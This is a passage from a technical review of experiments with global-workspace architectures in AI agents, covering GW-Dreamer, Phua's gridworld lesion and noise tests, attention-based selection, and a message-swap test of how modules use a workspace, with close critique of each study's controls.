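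4. The policy practises. It starts from one real scene and picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy picks again, for a set number of steps. The predicted rewards then train the policy.

The reward at each step is minus the shape's distance from the centre in pixels, minus ten times its angle from upright in radians. If the red egg starts 8 pixels to the left of the centre and a quarter-turn from upright, the reward is −8 − 15.7 = −23.7. A move to the right raises it by 1 and a turn in the correct direction raises it by 0.98, so the two kinds of action help about equally. The shortest solution takes 8 moves and 16 turns. In an imagined episode, the agent works through a sequence like this without seeing another picture, and the world model predicts only ten numbers at a time.

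GW-Dreamer imagines experience only during training. When the trained agent acts, its policy maps the world model's current state to an action without comparing possible futures. Shanahan's hand-built robot rehearsed each turn before making it, so it could respond to a change in a colour's value at its next decision, whereas GW-Dreamer would need more training.

Maytié and colleagues compared GW-Dreamer with five other agents. PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a standard reinforcement learning method without a world model. They set a criterion at 75 per cent of the best return any agent achieved, where return means total reward, and counted the real steps each agent took to reach it:

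| Agent | Input | World model | Real steps to the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Images only | No | Just under 1,000,000 |
| VAE-PPO | Separate VAE codes for picture and list | No | 400,000 |
| GW-PPO | Workspace code | No | 200,000 |
| Dreamer | Images and lists | Yes | About 200,000 |
| VAE-Dreamer | Separate VAE codes for picture and list | Yes | About 200,000 |
| GW-Dreamer | Workspace code | Yes | 20,000 |

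In the table, switching from separate codes to the workspace code halved the steps needed by agents without a world model. Adding a world model halved the steps needed by agents with separate codes. If these two effects multiplied, GW-Dreamer would need about 100,000 steps, but it needed only a fifth of that. The workspace code therefore seems especially well suited to imagination, perhaps because it is easy for a world model to predict.

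The shaded bands around the learning curves show variation between neighbouring episodes, not between training runs with different seeds, so the twofold differences could partly be luck. A tenfold difference is much harder to explain by luck. An agent that trains on more imagined episodes per real step will usually need fewer real steps, so a fair comparison has to hold this ratio equal.

GW-Dreamer learned faster than Dreamer, but its final return was slightly lower. The project's summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes the group's agents as outperforming leading methods such as DreamerV3. That is true of the number of steps needed in this one task, but not of the final score.

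### Losing a sense

The researchers then froze the trained agents and removed either the pictures or the lists. Performance collapsed in the three agents that received both inputs without a workspace (VAE-PPO, Dreamer and VAE-Dreamer). GW-PPO and GW-Dreamer stayed above the criterion and close to their normal performance, averaged over ten trials.

The result is striking, but the two groups had been trained differently. The 2025 workspace was trained on the four losses above and a fifth for rebuilding each sense from a blend of both. Three of the five (translation and the two cycles) require the code to work when only one sense supplies it, so the workspace had been trained for this situation. The other agents had always received both inputs. The experimenters also adjusted the workspace agents for the missing sense by setting its weight to 0 and the other's to 1. A robot with a failing camera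 would have to detect the failure and change the weights itself.

A common way to prepare agents for missing senses is to hide some of their input during training. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), agents whose world models trained with random parts of the input hidden reached similar or slightly higher final scores on six simulated tasks and learned more steadily. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) describes a version for a real robot that hides whichever sense the policy depends on most. GW-Dreamer should have been compared with a Dreamer trained this way.

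An agent that copes with missing inputs without special training would still be useful. According to *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026), robots that learn by imitation have little protection against failed sensors, and methods for handling missing inputs need retraining for each new pattern of loss. The workspace agents' policies did not need retraining.

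Another difficulty is that in Simple Shapes the agent can lose either the picture or the list without losing any information it needs, because each contains all of it. A real robot's senses overlap much less. If the warehouse robot's microphones fail, alignment will not let its camera detect a crash behind a wall. Factory would have been a better test, because its images leave out the table whenever the robot faces the wrong way, but the researchers ran the dreaming agents only in Simple Shapes.

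### What produces the tenfold gain

Pretraining accounts for at least some of the speed. The 20,000 steps don't include the data used to train the workspace beforehand, which the researchers sampled at random from the environment. In Maytié and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the workspace for the same world learned from up to 500,000 scenes, 25 times as many as GW-Dreamer's real steps. Standard Dreamer had no such pretraining. A simulator can easily generate random scenes, but a physical robot would have to go and find them. Maytié and colleagues acknowledge that random data may not cover a more complex environment, and that an expert might have to collect the data instead.

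VAE-Dreamer controls for part of this advantage. It used the same pretrained VAEs as GW-Dreamer but took about ten times as many steps, so compressing each sense in advance cannot explain GW-Dreamer's lead. But GW-Dreamer was also the only agent with a world model that had the later stage of pretraining, in which the encoders and decoders learned from matched pairs.

This stage taught the agent how the senses correspond and reduced two codes of 10 numbers each to a single code of 10, so GW-Dreamer's world model had half as much to predict. The CLIP-like version did badly in the 2024 experiment, which suggests that alignment alone is not sufficient. The dreaming experiment did not include the CLIP-like version or the version without cycle losses, so it does not show which part of the workspace's training makes imagined practice effective.

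Testing one more agent would narrow down the explanation. An ordinary network could learn from the same matched scenes to compress both VAE codes into 10 numbers and reconstruct them, without aligning the senses or translating between them. If a Dreamer using that code also needed only 20,000 steps, compression and pretraining would be enough to explain the result. If it needed far more, the advantage would come from learning how the senses correspond.

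My own reading would put most of the gain down to a good joint representation learned in advance.

The survey *World Models* (2026) lists the global workspace as one of several ways to combine input from different senses in a single world model. Combining senses this way is useful for control, but it does not require most of the features that distinguish a global workspace.

### Actions as a second kind of input

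The same design can link what an agent sees with what it does. In *Sensorimotor Affordances in a Global Latent Workspace*, Kuske and VanRullen (2025) looked for affordances, the actions a scene makes possible, such as jumping over a gap. They trained an agent on Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional jumping and puzzle game, and recorded 850,000 pairs of images and actions. They trained a workspace to align each image with the action the agent took.

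Given an image alone, the workspace's motor decoder produced the right action values 74 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess the most common action. Except for rotation, scenes that called for similar movements also lay close together in the workspace. This grouping was clearer than in a VAE trained only on images, as expected, since only the workspace had received the actions.

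The workspace learned from an agent that had already finished its training, and it never controlled that agent. Kuske and VanRullen describe it as still an encoder-decoder structure, not a fully integrated agent. The study shows that a workspace can hold information useful for choosing actions, but it does not show that any agent chooses better with it.

### Selection, the missing part

GW-Dreamer only weakly satisfies the first of Butlin and colleagues' four properties. It has two specialised modules, but one of them supplies exact facts from the simulator, which no robot's senses do. Its workspace is small, holding 10 numbers while the modules supply 20, but nothing selects what enters it, because each sense always has a weight of one half. While GW-Dreamer acts, the workspace sends nothing back to the modules, and its contents do not influence what enters next.

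Fixed weights also produce odd results when the inputs conflict. When Maytié and colleagues gave the workspace a picture of a shape and a list that gave a different colour and size, the blended code decoded to a shape with an intermediate colour and size. In Baars's theory, the two inputs would compete and one would win.

The group has since studied selection separately. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) added a small selector to a frozen workspace. The selector starts with an equal blend of the senses, compares each sense's code with the blend, and turns the similarities into weights for the senses. The researchers corrupted all but one of the senses with noise and trained only the selector, so any improvement had to come from selection.

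The selector learned to give less weight to corrupted inputs. On Simple Shapes it had 4,544 trainable parameters, against 92,578 and 113,340 for two rival systems, and it outperformed both at most noise levels not seen in training. It also carried over to new questions about the shapes. When a sense that had always been noisy in training became the only clean one, the selector's accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent, while the accuracy of the version with random weights collapsed.

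This is the group's best-controlled evidence that selection is useful, because the workspace is identical with and without the selector. But the baseline uses random weights, and equal weights, as in GW-Dreamer, would have been more informative. The tasks also involved classifying single scenes, and films from their posters and synopses, so no agent had to act on the result.

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) describes a system that adds two numbers by selecting which module may use the workspace at each moment. To work out 3 + 2, it lets the input module write 2, calls an add-one module three times, and then calls the output module. On additions left out of training, it did better than two standard networks in all but one test.

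The comparison favours the workspace system, because the researchers built its add-one module by hand while the standard networks had to learn addition from scratch. The component that chooses the modules receives only the number of additions to make, so it can follow a plan but cannot respond to what the workspace currently holds. A robot would need to do that if its plan went wrong halfway.

None of these experiments combines selection with training on imagined experience. A direct test would blur GW-Dreamer's pictures partway through an episode, without signalling the change, and compare fixed equal weights with the learned selector. The world model could help too, since a picture that differs sharply from its prediction may mean the camera has failed.

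## Removing the workspace and adding noise in gridworld agents

GW-Dreamer kept working when it lost one of its senses. Phua's *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (December 2025) instead reports three experiments that changed the internal parts of small gridworld agents. The first removed a component that monitors the agent's own state, the second shrank the workspace, and the third added noise to it. The first two results follow largely from the way Phua wired the agents. The third is more surprising, because noise only about 4 per cent of the size of the signal badly damaged the workspace agent, while an agent with a self-model withstood more than ten times as much. Phua's controls narrow down the possible causes but don't identify which one is responsible.

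### Four agents that copy an expert

Phua wanted to test more than global workspace theory. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. On this view, seeing red consciously takes some representation of one's own seeing. Phua built four agents:

- The feedforward agent has no memory and reacts to what it sees now.
- The recurrent agent has an ordinary memory.
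- The workspace agent has a workspace with four slots of 16 numbers each, so 64 numbers in all.
- The self-model agent has the same workspace and a self-model, a component that condenses the agent's internal state into a summary.

Phua chose four slots to match estimates of human visual working memory. The agents act in MiniGrid, a standard gridworld, where they see an area of 7 × 7 cells and choose among seven actions. Each episode lasts up to 32 steps.

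All four agents learned by behaviour cloning, like the sound-finding agent whose workspace helped only at small sizes. Each copied an expert program that knew the rules perfectly, for 4,000 episodes, or 8,000 in the noise experiment. Phua trained 20 seeds of each design for the main comparisons. An extra training signal rewarded the self-model agent's confidence output for predicting whether its next report would be right.

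### Confidence without a self-model

In the first task, the agent walks to a zone where one of two kinds of cue appears briefly, sometimes very faintly. It then walks to one of two other zones to report which kind it was. On half the trials it also has to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. A number above 0.5 counts as a bet, which earns 1 if the report was right and loses 1 if it was wrong. A lower number neither earns nor loses anything. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) had earlier used wagering to study metacognitive networks, in which a second network judges the performance of the first.

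Phua scored the match between confidence and correctness with the type 2 AUROC. This is the probability that the agent was more confident on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. For example, if the agent was right three times, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and wrong twice, with confidence 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 0.83. *How to measure metacognition* gives the equivalent definition as an area under a curve, where 0.5 is chance. According to *The future of metacognition research*, the score is unaffected by a general tendency to be over- or underconfident but changes with accuracy at the task itself.

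The agents with a working self-model reported the cue correctly on 88.5 per cent of trials and scored 0.92 for confidence. Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros and retested the same trained agents. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.2 per cent, but the confidence score fell to exactly 0.50 in all 20 seeds.

Most of this result could have been predicted from the wiring without running the experiment. The network that chooses actions reads the workspace directly in this experiment, so setting the self-model to zeros cannot affect it. The confidence output reads only the self-model, so with zeros there it receives the same input on every trial and has to give nearly the same answer, which was about 0.54. If confidence never varies, every pair of trials is a tie, and ties score 0.50.

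The agent's ability to learn a score of 0.92 is more informative, as are some of Phua's checks. The self-model reduced 89 input numbers to roughly two independent dimensions, and it predicted correctness 5.1 points better than a standard statistical summary of the same size. When Phua left the self-model on and removed the workspace, the confidence score fell to 0.49. The agent also declined more bets (13.6 per cent, against 4.4 per cent with the full workspace), although an agent with nothing left to monitor might have been expected to become overconfident, since nothing contradicts it.

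None of these checks shows that good confidence needs a self-model. To show that, Phua would have had to train an agent whose confidence output reads the workspace directly. In the one seed where Phua investigated why the self-model failed, a simple readout of the workspace did better than the self-model.

*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a network with no self-model in which the same kind of dissociation appeared without being wired in. One output names what is in an image, another gives the probability that the name is right, and both read the same layer. The researchers scaled the first layer's activity down to a hundredth of normal in 100 trained networks. The networks could still tell the images apart fairly well, but their confidence no longer predicted when they were right. The damage reached both outputs equally, so the difference between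 them came from what the networks had learned. Damage to the shared last layer did not selectively harm confidence.

Phua compares the lesioned agents to people with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual cortex and can often judge what is in the blind part of their visual field while insisting that they see nothing there. The comparison is loose, partly because patients typically have very low confidence and call their answers guesses, whereas the agents' constant confidence of 0.54 is just high enough for them to bet every time. The damage is also in a different place. *The nature of blindsight* describes a workspace account in which local visual circuits still function but can no longer ignite the global workspace. In Phua's agents, the lesion removes only the monitor, and the cue stays in the workspace. Someone who accepts global workspace theory would therefore expect the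 cue to remain access conscious in such an agent, if any of its contents were.

Phua's self-model may also not be the kind of representation that higher-order theories require. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, point out that every layer of a network represents the layer before it, so a representation of a representation is too easy to produce. They also doubt that confidence is enough, because AI systems can compute it so simply. They think a higher-order representation should capture the process that turns an input into a first-order representation. Their networks take the weights of other networks as input and learn to distinguish networks trained on images from networks trained on sounds. Phua's self-model summarises the agent's current state and learns to predict errors, which is much closer to the confidence estimates that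 Kanai and colleagues consider insufficient.

The gain in control is modest even if one accepts the label. An agent that is right 88.2 per cent of the time and always bets earns 0.882 − 0.118 = 0.764 per trial on average. With perfect knowledge of its own errors it would earn 0.882, about 15 per cent more. The agent's confidence affects only its bets, since it does not use it to decide whether to look at a faint cue again. A warehouse robot could use its confidence that way before turning into a dark aisle, which would make confidence part of how it controls its behaviour.

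Vargas Mazuera, Kastel and colleagues (2025) added a monitoring network to reinforcement learning agents in *MAPS*. Combining that network with a cascade model, in which activation builds up gradually, helped the agents learn in social environments, especially where obstacles moved. The cascade played the central role, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the monitoring network alone. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), agents learned to communicate without any component set aside for a self. In all five seeds, an agent still responded more strongly when the experimenters corrupted its own contribution to the shared signal than when they corrupted its partner's. The mismatch also triggered a corrective response, so this self-monitoring changed the agents' behaviour.

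### Two cues that only the workspace carries

The second task tests memory. The agent sees two brief cues, a colour and a kind of object, and then moves around an empty room while remembering both. An early signal asks for the colour and a later one for the object. An episode counts as a success only if both reports are right. Phua gave the workspace agent four, two or no slots:

| Slots | Both reports right | Broadcast index | Ignition sharpness |
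|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 28.1% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.0% | 0 (by definition) | 0 |

The success rates are averages over 20 seeds with 32 test episodes each, and the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Phua gives the standardised size of the drop as 9.70 in the results and 1.65 in the closing discussion, but only 9.70 is consistent with the success rates.

The lesioned agents' zero in the bottom row is lower than guessing would produce. An agent that picked among seven actions at random would get both reports right about once in 49 episodes, or roughly 13 times in 640. The lesioned agents therefore seem to have fallen back on fixed habits.

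In this task, Phua used "strong-lesion" wiring, in which the workspace is the only path from the cues to the reports. An agent without a workspace therefore cannot succeed, however good its memory is. The feedforward and recurrent agents chose the right action on 16.1 and 15.2 per cent of steps, hardly better than the one in seven expected of agents that never saw the cues. They are not proper controls, because they did not receive the same information as the workspace agent.

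So the experiment shows that the agent depends on its workspace, but not that the workspace is better than another design. Testing whether it is better would require the recurrent agent to see the cues and have a memory of 64 numbers, which should be enough to hold two cues for 32 steps.

One result from the noise experiment is a fairer comparison. Phua tested a recurrent agent that had a self-model but no workspace, and let it see the cues. Before any noise was added, it chose the right report about 80 per cent of the time, while the workspace agent was right every time. The workspace might give a real advantage, but the comparison agent was run with only five seeds, whose results varied widely, and its self-model may have hurt its performance.

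Two slots should be enough for two cues, so the failure in the middle row also needs explaining. Phua showed some agents a series of distractors after the cue and tracked the cue's trace in the workspace. The trace lasted through four distractors with four slots, but was gone by the second with two, because new entries overwrote old ones. In Baars's theory, selection should protect information that matters for the task, but it did not do so here. The failure at two slots may be due to poor selection as much as to lack of space.

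Phua also made the cut after training, so the agents never had a chance to learn to manage with two slots.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* shows that removing a workspace can give misleading results. Its main system is a small language model whose modules each hold half of the facts, such as who has the football and where each person is. Switching off the workspace lowered the model's score on questions that need both halves from 98 per cent to between 21 and 27 per cent. A good predictor with only the answering module's own facts would have scored between 46 and 53 per cent. The trained modules had come to rely on the workspace so heavily that they did not make full use of their own facts without it.

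Removing a workspace can also fail to show that a model uses it. In two other models from the same study, the modules had a second route between them, and switching off the workspace reduced their correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But when the researchers replaced one message in the workspace with a message from another input, 76 and 134 answers changed to the one that combined the new message with the receiving module's own facts. Matched noise produced only 3 and 2 such answers, so the models were using the workspace.

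The same test distinguishes two ways of using a workspace. A module may combine the broadcast with its own information, as global workspace theory proposes, or it may just pass on an answer that another module computed. In Phua's memory task, each report requires only one cue, so the agent doesn't need to combine information from different specialists. A simple buffer that stores the cue and passes it on would be enough.

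### What the broadcast and ignition scores measure

Phua also reports that the "neural signatures" of a workspace fall along with behaviour. The broadcast index for a slot is calculated from how similar its contents are to those of each other slot. These similarities are scaled into shares that add up to 1, and the index is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. With four slots, the highest possible score is 1 − 3 × 1/9 = 0.67, which occurs when a slot is equally similar to the three others and each share is a third. With two slots, there is only one other slot, so its share is 1 and the score is 1 − 1 = 0.

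The formula therefore gives the drop from 0.66 to 0.03 whenever the number of slots falls from four to two, whatever the agent does. The index also doesn't measure how many modules receive the contents. Four slots holding identical copies of one cue would get the top score.

Ignition sharpness is the steepest jump in the workspace's overall activity, so it has to be zero when there is no workspace. The difference between four slots and two is less certain than it looks from the averages alone, because the ranges of plausible values overlap (0.06 to 0.26 for four slots and 0.02 to 0.10 for two).

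Phua also tested whether a simple decoder could read the stimulus from the agent's internal numbers while blocking the agent's report. The decoder could do so almost perfectly with any workspace from one to four slots, but not at all without a workspace. Phua interprets this as a sharp break at complete removal but does not claim to have found a precise threshold, and the test used only five seeds. With half the slots, the decoder could still read the stimulus, but agents failed to report both cues in most episodes, so holding the information was evidently not enough for them to use it.

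### A little noise in the workspace

For the third experiment Phua returned to the memory task and added random noise to the slots, after the agent had written to them and before it read them. This imitates a fault inside the agent, which Phua preferred to noisy images because ordinary vision networks can easily learn to filter those. The slots' numbers have a standard deviation of 1, so a noise level of 0.04 means noise about 4 per cent as large as the signal. The main measure is the noise level at which the agent's reports fall to 75 per cent correct:

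| Agent | Where the noise went | Noise level at 75% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace agent | Slots | About 0.04 |
| The same, trained with standard measures against overfitting | Slots | 0.033 |
| The same, trained with noise in its slots | Slots | 0.035 |
| Workspace agent with an extra learned layer before the action (5 seeds) | Slots | 0.023 |
| Self-model agent | Slots | Above 0.50 |
| Self-model agent with the self-model off | Slots | Above 0.50 |
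| Recurrent agent with a self-model and no workspace (5 seeds) | Recurrent memory | 0.063 |

The workspace agent started at 100 per cent and had fallen close to chance by a noise level of 0.10. The self-model agent was still above 80 per cent at 0.50, the highest level Phua tried.

Phua's explanation is broadcast amplification. The network that chooses the workspace agent's actions reads the slots directly, with no filter for errors, so the workspace spreads noise as widely as information. In Phua's account, the self-model agent has a monitor that provides quality control. Phua proposes this as a design principle and suggests that the two mechanisms evolved together.

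The experiment doesn't test the "broadcast" part of the explanation, because Phua never varied how many modules read the slots. A single reader, the network that chooses actions, is enough to produce the errors, since any memory that an agent reads directly will pass on its noise. The recurrent agent in the bottom row has no workspace, and its threshold of 0.063 is not much better. That threshold is hard to compare with the others, because the noise was added to a different kind of memory and the agent started at only 80 per cent, but it gives no reason to think the workspace in particular is responsible.

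The noise also entered all the slots directly rather than through one faulty specialist, so the experiment cannot show how far an error in one sense would spread to the others. If the warehouse robot's microphone developed a hum, the competition for the workspace might keep it out altogether.

A rough calculation suggests why so little noise does so much damage. Suppose the choice between two reports depends on which side of a flat boundary the 64 workspace numbers fall. For noise of 0.04 to cause 25 per cent errors, the typical state has to be only about 0.027 from the boundary. That is about a third of one per cent of the length of the whole 64-number vector, which is about 8. The self-model agent, which stays above 80 per cent at a noise level of 0.50, would need a margin of at least 0.42, more than 15 times as wide. On this estimate, the workspace agent learned a code for the cues that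 noise disrupts much more easily than the self-model agent's code. Training an agent to copy an expert without noise does little to favour the more robust code.

### Why the self-model agent withstands noise

Phua's control experiment is evidence against the explanation that the self-model filters out the noise. In the standard self-model agent, the self-model's summary determines the action. Phua also tested a version with the self-model switched off, which reads the workspace directly, as the workspace agent does. This version withstood the noise just as well. Phua therefore warns against crediting the self-model's compression with the whole effect, and attributes the robustness more broadly to the training or architecture of this family of agents.

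Phua then tested compression by replacing the self-model with other components that process the workspace's contents before the action. The best of them, a small learned network, reached 88 per cent without noise but fell to 75 per cent at a noise level of 0.023. This does not rule out the idea that any bottleneck would be enough, because these components output 64 numbers, as many as the four slots hold together. The trained self-model uses only about two dimensions, so a fair test of compression would use a component with two or three outputs.

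The extra training signal is another possible explanation. The self-model agent learned to predict whether its own reports would be right, which may have pushed the workspace to keep clearly right and doubtful states further apart. This effect would already be built into how the workspace encodes states, so it would persist without the self-model, which fits the result with the self-model off. This explanation also fits the failure of the replacement components, which learned only by copying the expert. Phua did not test it by running a workspace agent with the same confidence training and no self-model.

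The failure of noise training is harder to explain. Networks trained with noise normally learn to tolerate it, but the workspace agent trained with noise in its slots did no better than the others. Perhaps the training noise was too weak, or the design makes it difficult to learn a more noise-tolerant code.

The size of the self-model agent's advantage is also uncertain. In the smaller run, with five seeds, three self-model agents stayed above 75 per cent up to a noise level of 0.50, while the other two fell to 75 per cent at about 0.17. Those two still did several times better than the workspace agent, but the difference between seeds suggests that the design does not reliably produce a robust agent.

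Tolerance of noise in the workspace is also only one kind of robustness. Phua measured how far each agent's accuracy fell when the test conditions differed from those in training, and found that agents with higher broadcast and confidence scores lost more. But the agents without a workspace were close to chance to begin with and had little accuracy to lose, so this result doesn't show that a workspace or a self-model makes an agent worse at handling new situations. Comparing agents with equal starting accuracy might give a different result.

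### Perturbational complexity

Integrated information theory, a rival of global workspace theory, ties consciousness to how far a system forms an integrated whole. Researchers use a related measure in people, the perturbational complexity index. They stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the response at many points, and calculate how compressible the recording is. A response that is harder to compress counts as more complex.

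Phua imitated this by injecting a pulse of noise and compressing the record of what followed. The workspace agent had the lowest score, 0.33, compared with 0.78 for the recurrent agent and 0.84 for the feedforward one, although it might be expected to score highest if a workspace integrates information. Phua suggests that a shared bottleneck makes activity more repetitive and easier to compress, while an agent that is failing at its task can produce a lot of disorderly activity that looks complex. The pulse and the recording were also supposed to involve the workspace, which the two simpler agents do not have, so the scores may not measure the same thing. Phua treats the result as a warning against applying a measure designed for brains to machines, not as evidence against the theory.

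### Replies and replications

These experiments from 2026 seem to have no published reply or replication. The nearest work from that year tests how modules use a workspace, or looks for self-monitoring that develops without a built-in self-model, but none of it repeats Phua's noise test. Repeating the test would take little compute, since the agents are small and the episodes last only 32 steps. A replication could start by running more seeds of the self-model agent to measure how often it fails at 0.17, then add the workspace agent with confidence training and a recurrent agent that can see the cues.

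## How the cases compare and what a decisive test requires

This report has covered thirteen comparisons or attempted comparisons so far. The last column of the table matters most, because an agent with more information than the one it is compared with will usually do better, whatever its architecture.

| Agent | Function claimed | What the researchers varied | Control agent | Result | Did the control have the same information? |
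|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan's robot | Imagination, appraisal | Nothing | None | Turned to the good cylinder in one run | No control |
| CC-Bot2 | Action selection | Nothing | Rival programs | Won on humanness, behind the game's own bot | Not matched |
| NeuroBot | Action selection, simple appraisal | Nothing | Rival programs | Close second | Not matched |
| Happiness agent on a grid | Appraisal, attention | Candidates admitted (1 to 5), other settings | None | Small, uneven differences | No control |
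| Robots with a Field of Consciousness | Planning, appraisal, taking another's view | Look-ahead, beliefs, the other agent's influence | The same agent with other settings | Longer look-ahead got past the obstacle | Mostly, but every agent had the field |
| Projective explorer | Curiosity | Geometry, and with it the assumed sensor error | Euclidean agent | Approached the object, while the Euclidean agent stayed put | No, it assumed a different sensor |
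| CP planner | Imagination | Bottleneck size | UP, which attends to all 64 cells | Ahead in unfamiliar worlds only | Yes, but CP had an extra training signal |
| Skipper | Planning whole routes | Attention, number of training mazes | Version without attention, other planners | Ahead after training on few mazes | Yes, but without the division into patches |
| Sound-finding agent | Action selection | Workspace size | Recurrent agent without attention or broadcast | Ahead at small sizes only | Yes |
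| Policies that change senses | Transfer | Parts of the workspace's training | CLIP-like version, AVAE | Only the full version transferred throughout | Yes |
| GW-Dreamer | Imagination during training | Type of code, world model | Dreamer and four others | 20,000 real steps against about 200,000 | No, Dreamer had no pretraining on matched scenes |
| Four-slot memory agent | Access to information | Slots (4, 2 or 0), noise | Feedforward and recurrent agents | 99.5% with four slots, 0% with none | No, the controls never received the cues |
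| Self-model agent | Judging its own answers | Self-model on or off | The same agent with the self-model off | Confidence score fell from 0.92 to 0.50 | No, the confidence output lost its only input |

### What the comparisons isolate

Shanahan's robot, CC-Bot2 and NeuroBot are demonstrations, because nobody varied their workspaces. Four other studies varied the size of the bottleneck. The CP planner gives the clearest result, since it did better with four or eight slots than with two, sixteen or all 64 cells. The sound-finding agent did about equally well at most sizes, and its lead over the control agent shrank because the control agent improved. For the happiness agent, the differences were too small to interpret. The four-slot agent was never trained with fewer slots.

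No experiment removed only the broadcast. The sound-finding control also lost its attention mechanism, and removing all four slots from the memory agent also removed its storage. In the study of policies that change senses, "broadcast" referred to decoders that the agent did not use while acting. The CP planner has the best control agent of the group but no broadcast to remove.

The researchers changed the perspective itself only in the projective explorer case, and even there both agents kept a first-person point of view and differed in its geometry. The robots with a Field of Consciousness all had the same field.

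Several of the largest gains come from comparisons in which the control agent lacked something it needed. When both agents had the same information, the gains were usually smaller and depended on conditions such as a small memory or an unfamiliar maze.

Researchers have almost never tested appraisal or motivation against a control agent. Shanahan's "reward" and "punish" neurons, NeuroBot's choice between chasing and fleeing, and the grid agent's happiness level were fixed parts of their designs. In the planning experiments, CP and UP estimated value in the same way, outside the bottleneck. The sound-finding agent copied an expert and had no reward of its own. GW-Dreamer learned from a reward that the environment supplied. Researchers compared only one motive between two designs, the curiosity of the projective explorer, and the assumed sensor error was enough to explain the difference.

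A direct test of appraisal would need two agents that make identical judgements of value. In one, the workspace would send the judgement "battery critically low" to every specialist. In the other, the judgement would go only to the component that chooses the action. If the first agent reached the charging dock more often, the gain would come from sharing the judgement, since both agents make it.

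### Checking whether a workspace is used

Even a well-designed ablation doesn't show what the modules do with a broadcast. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu, November 2026) offers a way to find out. Its main system is a language model with 6.9 million adjustable weights that reads short texts and answers questions about them. The model is not embodied and has no senses or actions.

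Each text describes a small world of four objects, four people and four places. One module reads only the records of who holds which object, and another reads only the records of where each person is. Two more modules have no records but compete for the workspace. The model runs four rounds for each word of its answer. In each round, every module writes a message, the workspace mixes the messages using learned weights, and all the modules receive the mixture before they next search their records. Only the module responsible for the question can produce the answer.

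Suppose a model has records that Jeff has the football, Jeff is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital, and it must answer "Where is the football?" The first module might send "Jeff", leaving the second to look up where Jeff is. If the first module also has access to the locations, it might instead send "room", which the second would only repeat. Both systems answer correctly, and both fail when someone cuts the channel between the modules. He and Wu call the first process recombination and the second relay, and only recombination matches global workspace theory.

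To tell the two apart, the researchers take a message from another story, in which Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen, and insert it into the first. A module that does not use the message still outputs "room". One that copies the location the other module computed outputs "kitchen". One that looks up Bill's location in its own records outputs "hospital", which is wrong for both stories and could come only from combining them.

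The full protocol has four tests:

1. Switch off the broadcast. Questions that need both modules should suffer, while questions that need only one should not. In the four main models, accuracy on the first kind fell by 69 to 78 percentage points and on the second by at most 2.3.
2. Swap a message. The models gave the combined answer ("hospital" in the example) in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the swap.
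3. Find out how the message acts. The researchers kept the swapped message but restored the answering module's original memory search, and the original answer came back in all but one case. When they instead changed only the search and left the original message in place, they reproduced the effect of the swap in all but one case. The message therefore works by telling the module whose record to look up.
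4. Check that one message serves several modules. In a separate version, three modules held people's locations, colours and access rights. A single swapped message made all three give their own combined answers in 84 per cent of episodes, up from 3 per cent.

The researchers checked the swap on small networks built to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. They then trained two models that differed only in their training data. For one, they scrambled the answering module's records during training, so that only the other module could work out the answer. With intact records, the two models answered 511 and 512 of 512 test questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. An ordinary swap, in which the relayed and combined answers are the same word, also gave identical results for both. The three-answer swap distinguished them, showing that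 one relayed in 511 cases and the other recombined in all 512.

### What a switched-off score means

The researchers compared three ways of switching off the broadcast, using four models with less training than the main ones. They replaced it with zeros, with an average of broadcasts from other stories, or with the whole broadcast from another story chosen at random. On questions that needed both modules, all three methods reduced the models' correct answers from between 332 and 404 out of 512 to between 108 and 140. On questions that needed one module, zeros and averages made little difference, but a broadcast from another story reduced correct answers by 8 to 76 because it misled modules that could have answered alone. The method of ablation can therefore lower scores for reasons unrelated to lost information.

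A switched-off score also needs something to compare it with. The researchers used a memory-only reference, the best score anyone could expect from the question and the answering module's own records. Suppose ten questions look identical to the location module, because it cannot tell who holds the football, and the right answer is "room" in six, "hospital" in three and "kitchen" in one. A module that always answers "room" gets six right, and no other strategy does better. Over a set of n questions, the limit is

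(1/n) × the sum, over all groups of questions that look identical, of the number with the group's most common answer

When the broadcast is zero, the model must give the same answer to every question in such a group, so it cannot beat this limit. The memory-only reference applies the same idea to how the researchers generated the stories. It was 271 of 512 questions for one set of stories and 238 for the other.

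With the workspace off, the main models scored well below the reference. Together they answered 488 of 2,048 two-module questions correctly, about what random guessing among four options would give, compared with 1,018 for the reference. With the workspace on, they answered 2,006 correctly. Losing the information in the broadcast therefore accounts for 988 of the 1,518 lost answers, and the modules' learned reliance on the workspace accounts for the other 530, about a third.

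The drop is therefore larger than the benefit of the broadcast. A model trained from the start without a broadcast might get closer to the reference, though it would have to learn the statistics of the stories to do so. The same caution applies to *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, where agents with no slots scored lower than random choice.

A small drop can also mislead. One model in the study had all the components of a workspace (modules, rounds, competition and a broadcast to every module), but one module could read all the records, so the modules didn't need one another's messages. Replacing the broadcast with one from a different question changed none of 2,048 answers.

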